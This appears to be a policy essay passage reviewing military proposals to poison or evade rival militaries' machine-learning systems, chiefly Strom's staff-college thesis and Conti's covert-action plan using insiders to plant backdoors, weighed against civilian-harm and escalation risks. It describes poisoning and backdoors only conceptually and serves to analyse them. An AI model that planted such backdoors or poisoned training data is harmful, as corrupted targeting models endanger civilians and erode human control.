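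Strom (2021) argues in *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a thesis for the US Marine Corps staff college, that the United States should invest in ways of deceiving machine-learning systems before it has to fight them. His reason is that soldiers fire at an enemy partly to frighten him into taking cover, and a machine feels no fear. He tested poisoning and a form of evasion on simple classifiers with simulated data, conditions far simpler than a battlefield.

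In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, urges the United States to poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia before a war begins. He proposes doing this as covert action, which American law allows only after the president formally authorises it and notifies Congress. Conti argues that poisoning costs far less than detecting and repairing it, and that an enemy who stops trusting his targeting software will have to return to slower human decisions. He thinks agents inside a laboratory or contractor would deliver the poison most effectively, though at high risk, so his plan doesn't depend on monitored channels.

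Conti wants poisoning to stay hidden and also to destroy the enemy's trust, but these aims partly conflict. A hidden backdoor is useful only while the enemy relies on the model, and he will lose confidence in it only if he sees it fail or hears about the poisoning. An army could use the backdoor once and then benefit from the doubt, as Giskes did unintentionally, but it could not keep both advantages for long.

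Conti accepts that the enemy may blame the United States if a corrupted system kills civilians. He also warns that America is especially exposed to retaliation because it uses so much open, commercial and foreign data. He proposes limiting the poisoned behaviour to clearly defined military situations. An insider who can run the model might be able to do this, but an army that poisons a model through its own radio traffic can't test it, so it can't promise that the behaviour will stay within those limits.

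Homeland Security News Wire lists economic losses, civilian harm and escalation among the possible results of data poisoning, because militaries increasingly mix their own data with commercial and public data. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo on military software, notes that failures of any kind can cause targeting errors and unintended escalation, even when a human formally makes the decision.

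If an army poisons an enemy's model so that it classifies the army's tanks as civilian cars, the tank crews are safer at first. But once the enemy has lost soldiers to tanks misclassified as cars, it may start shooting at cars, which puts civilians in danger.

Poisoning could also make a warning system raise more false alarms. If the system normally raises one on one day in 1,000, its owner gets one about every three years. If poisoning increases that to one day in 100, he gets three or four a year, any of which might come during a crisis. A deceiver who only wanted to degrade the model would not have intended this effect and might not know about it.

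The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, is less alarmed. It argues that military AI does not create vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, though the consequences may be greater, and that using AI offensively does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear war. That is probably right for most systems, but a poisoned model that advises on whether an attack is under way is more dangerous.

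The warnings about civilians seem stronger than the general warnings about escalation, because they apply even without a crisis. Garbo's story about Calais stopped mattering when the campaign ended, but a poisoned model may stay in use after the fighting stops or pass to another government. The army that staged messages for the model may then need to help remove them, much as armies hand over maps of their minefields, and it could do so only if it had kept a list of them.
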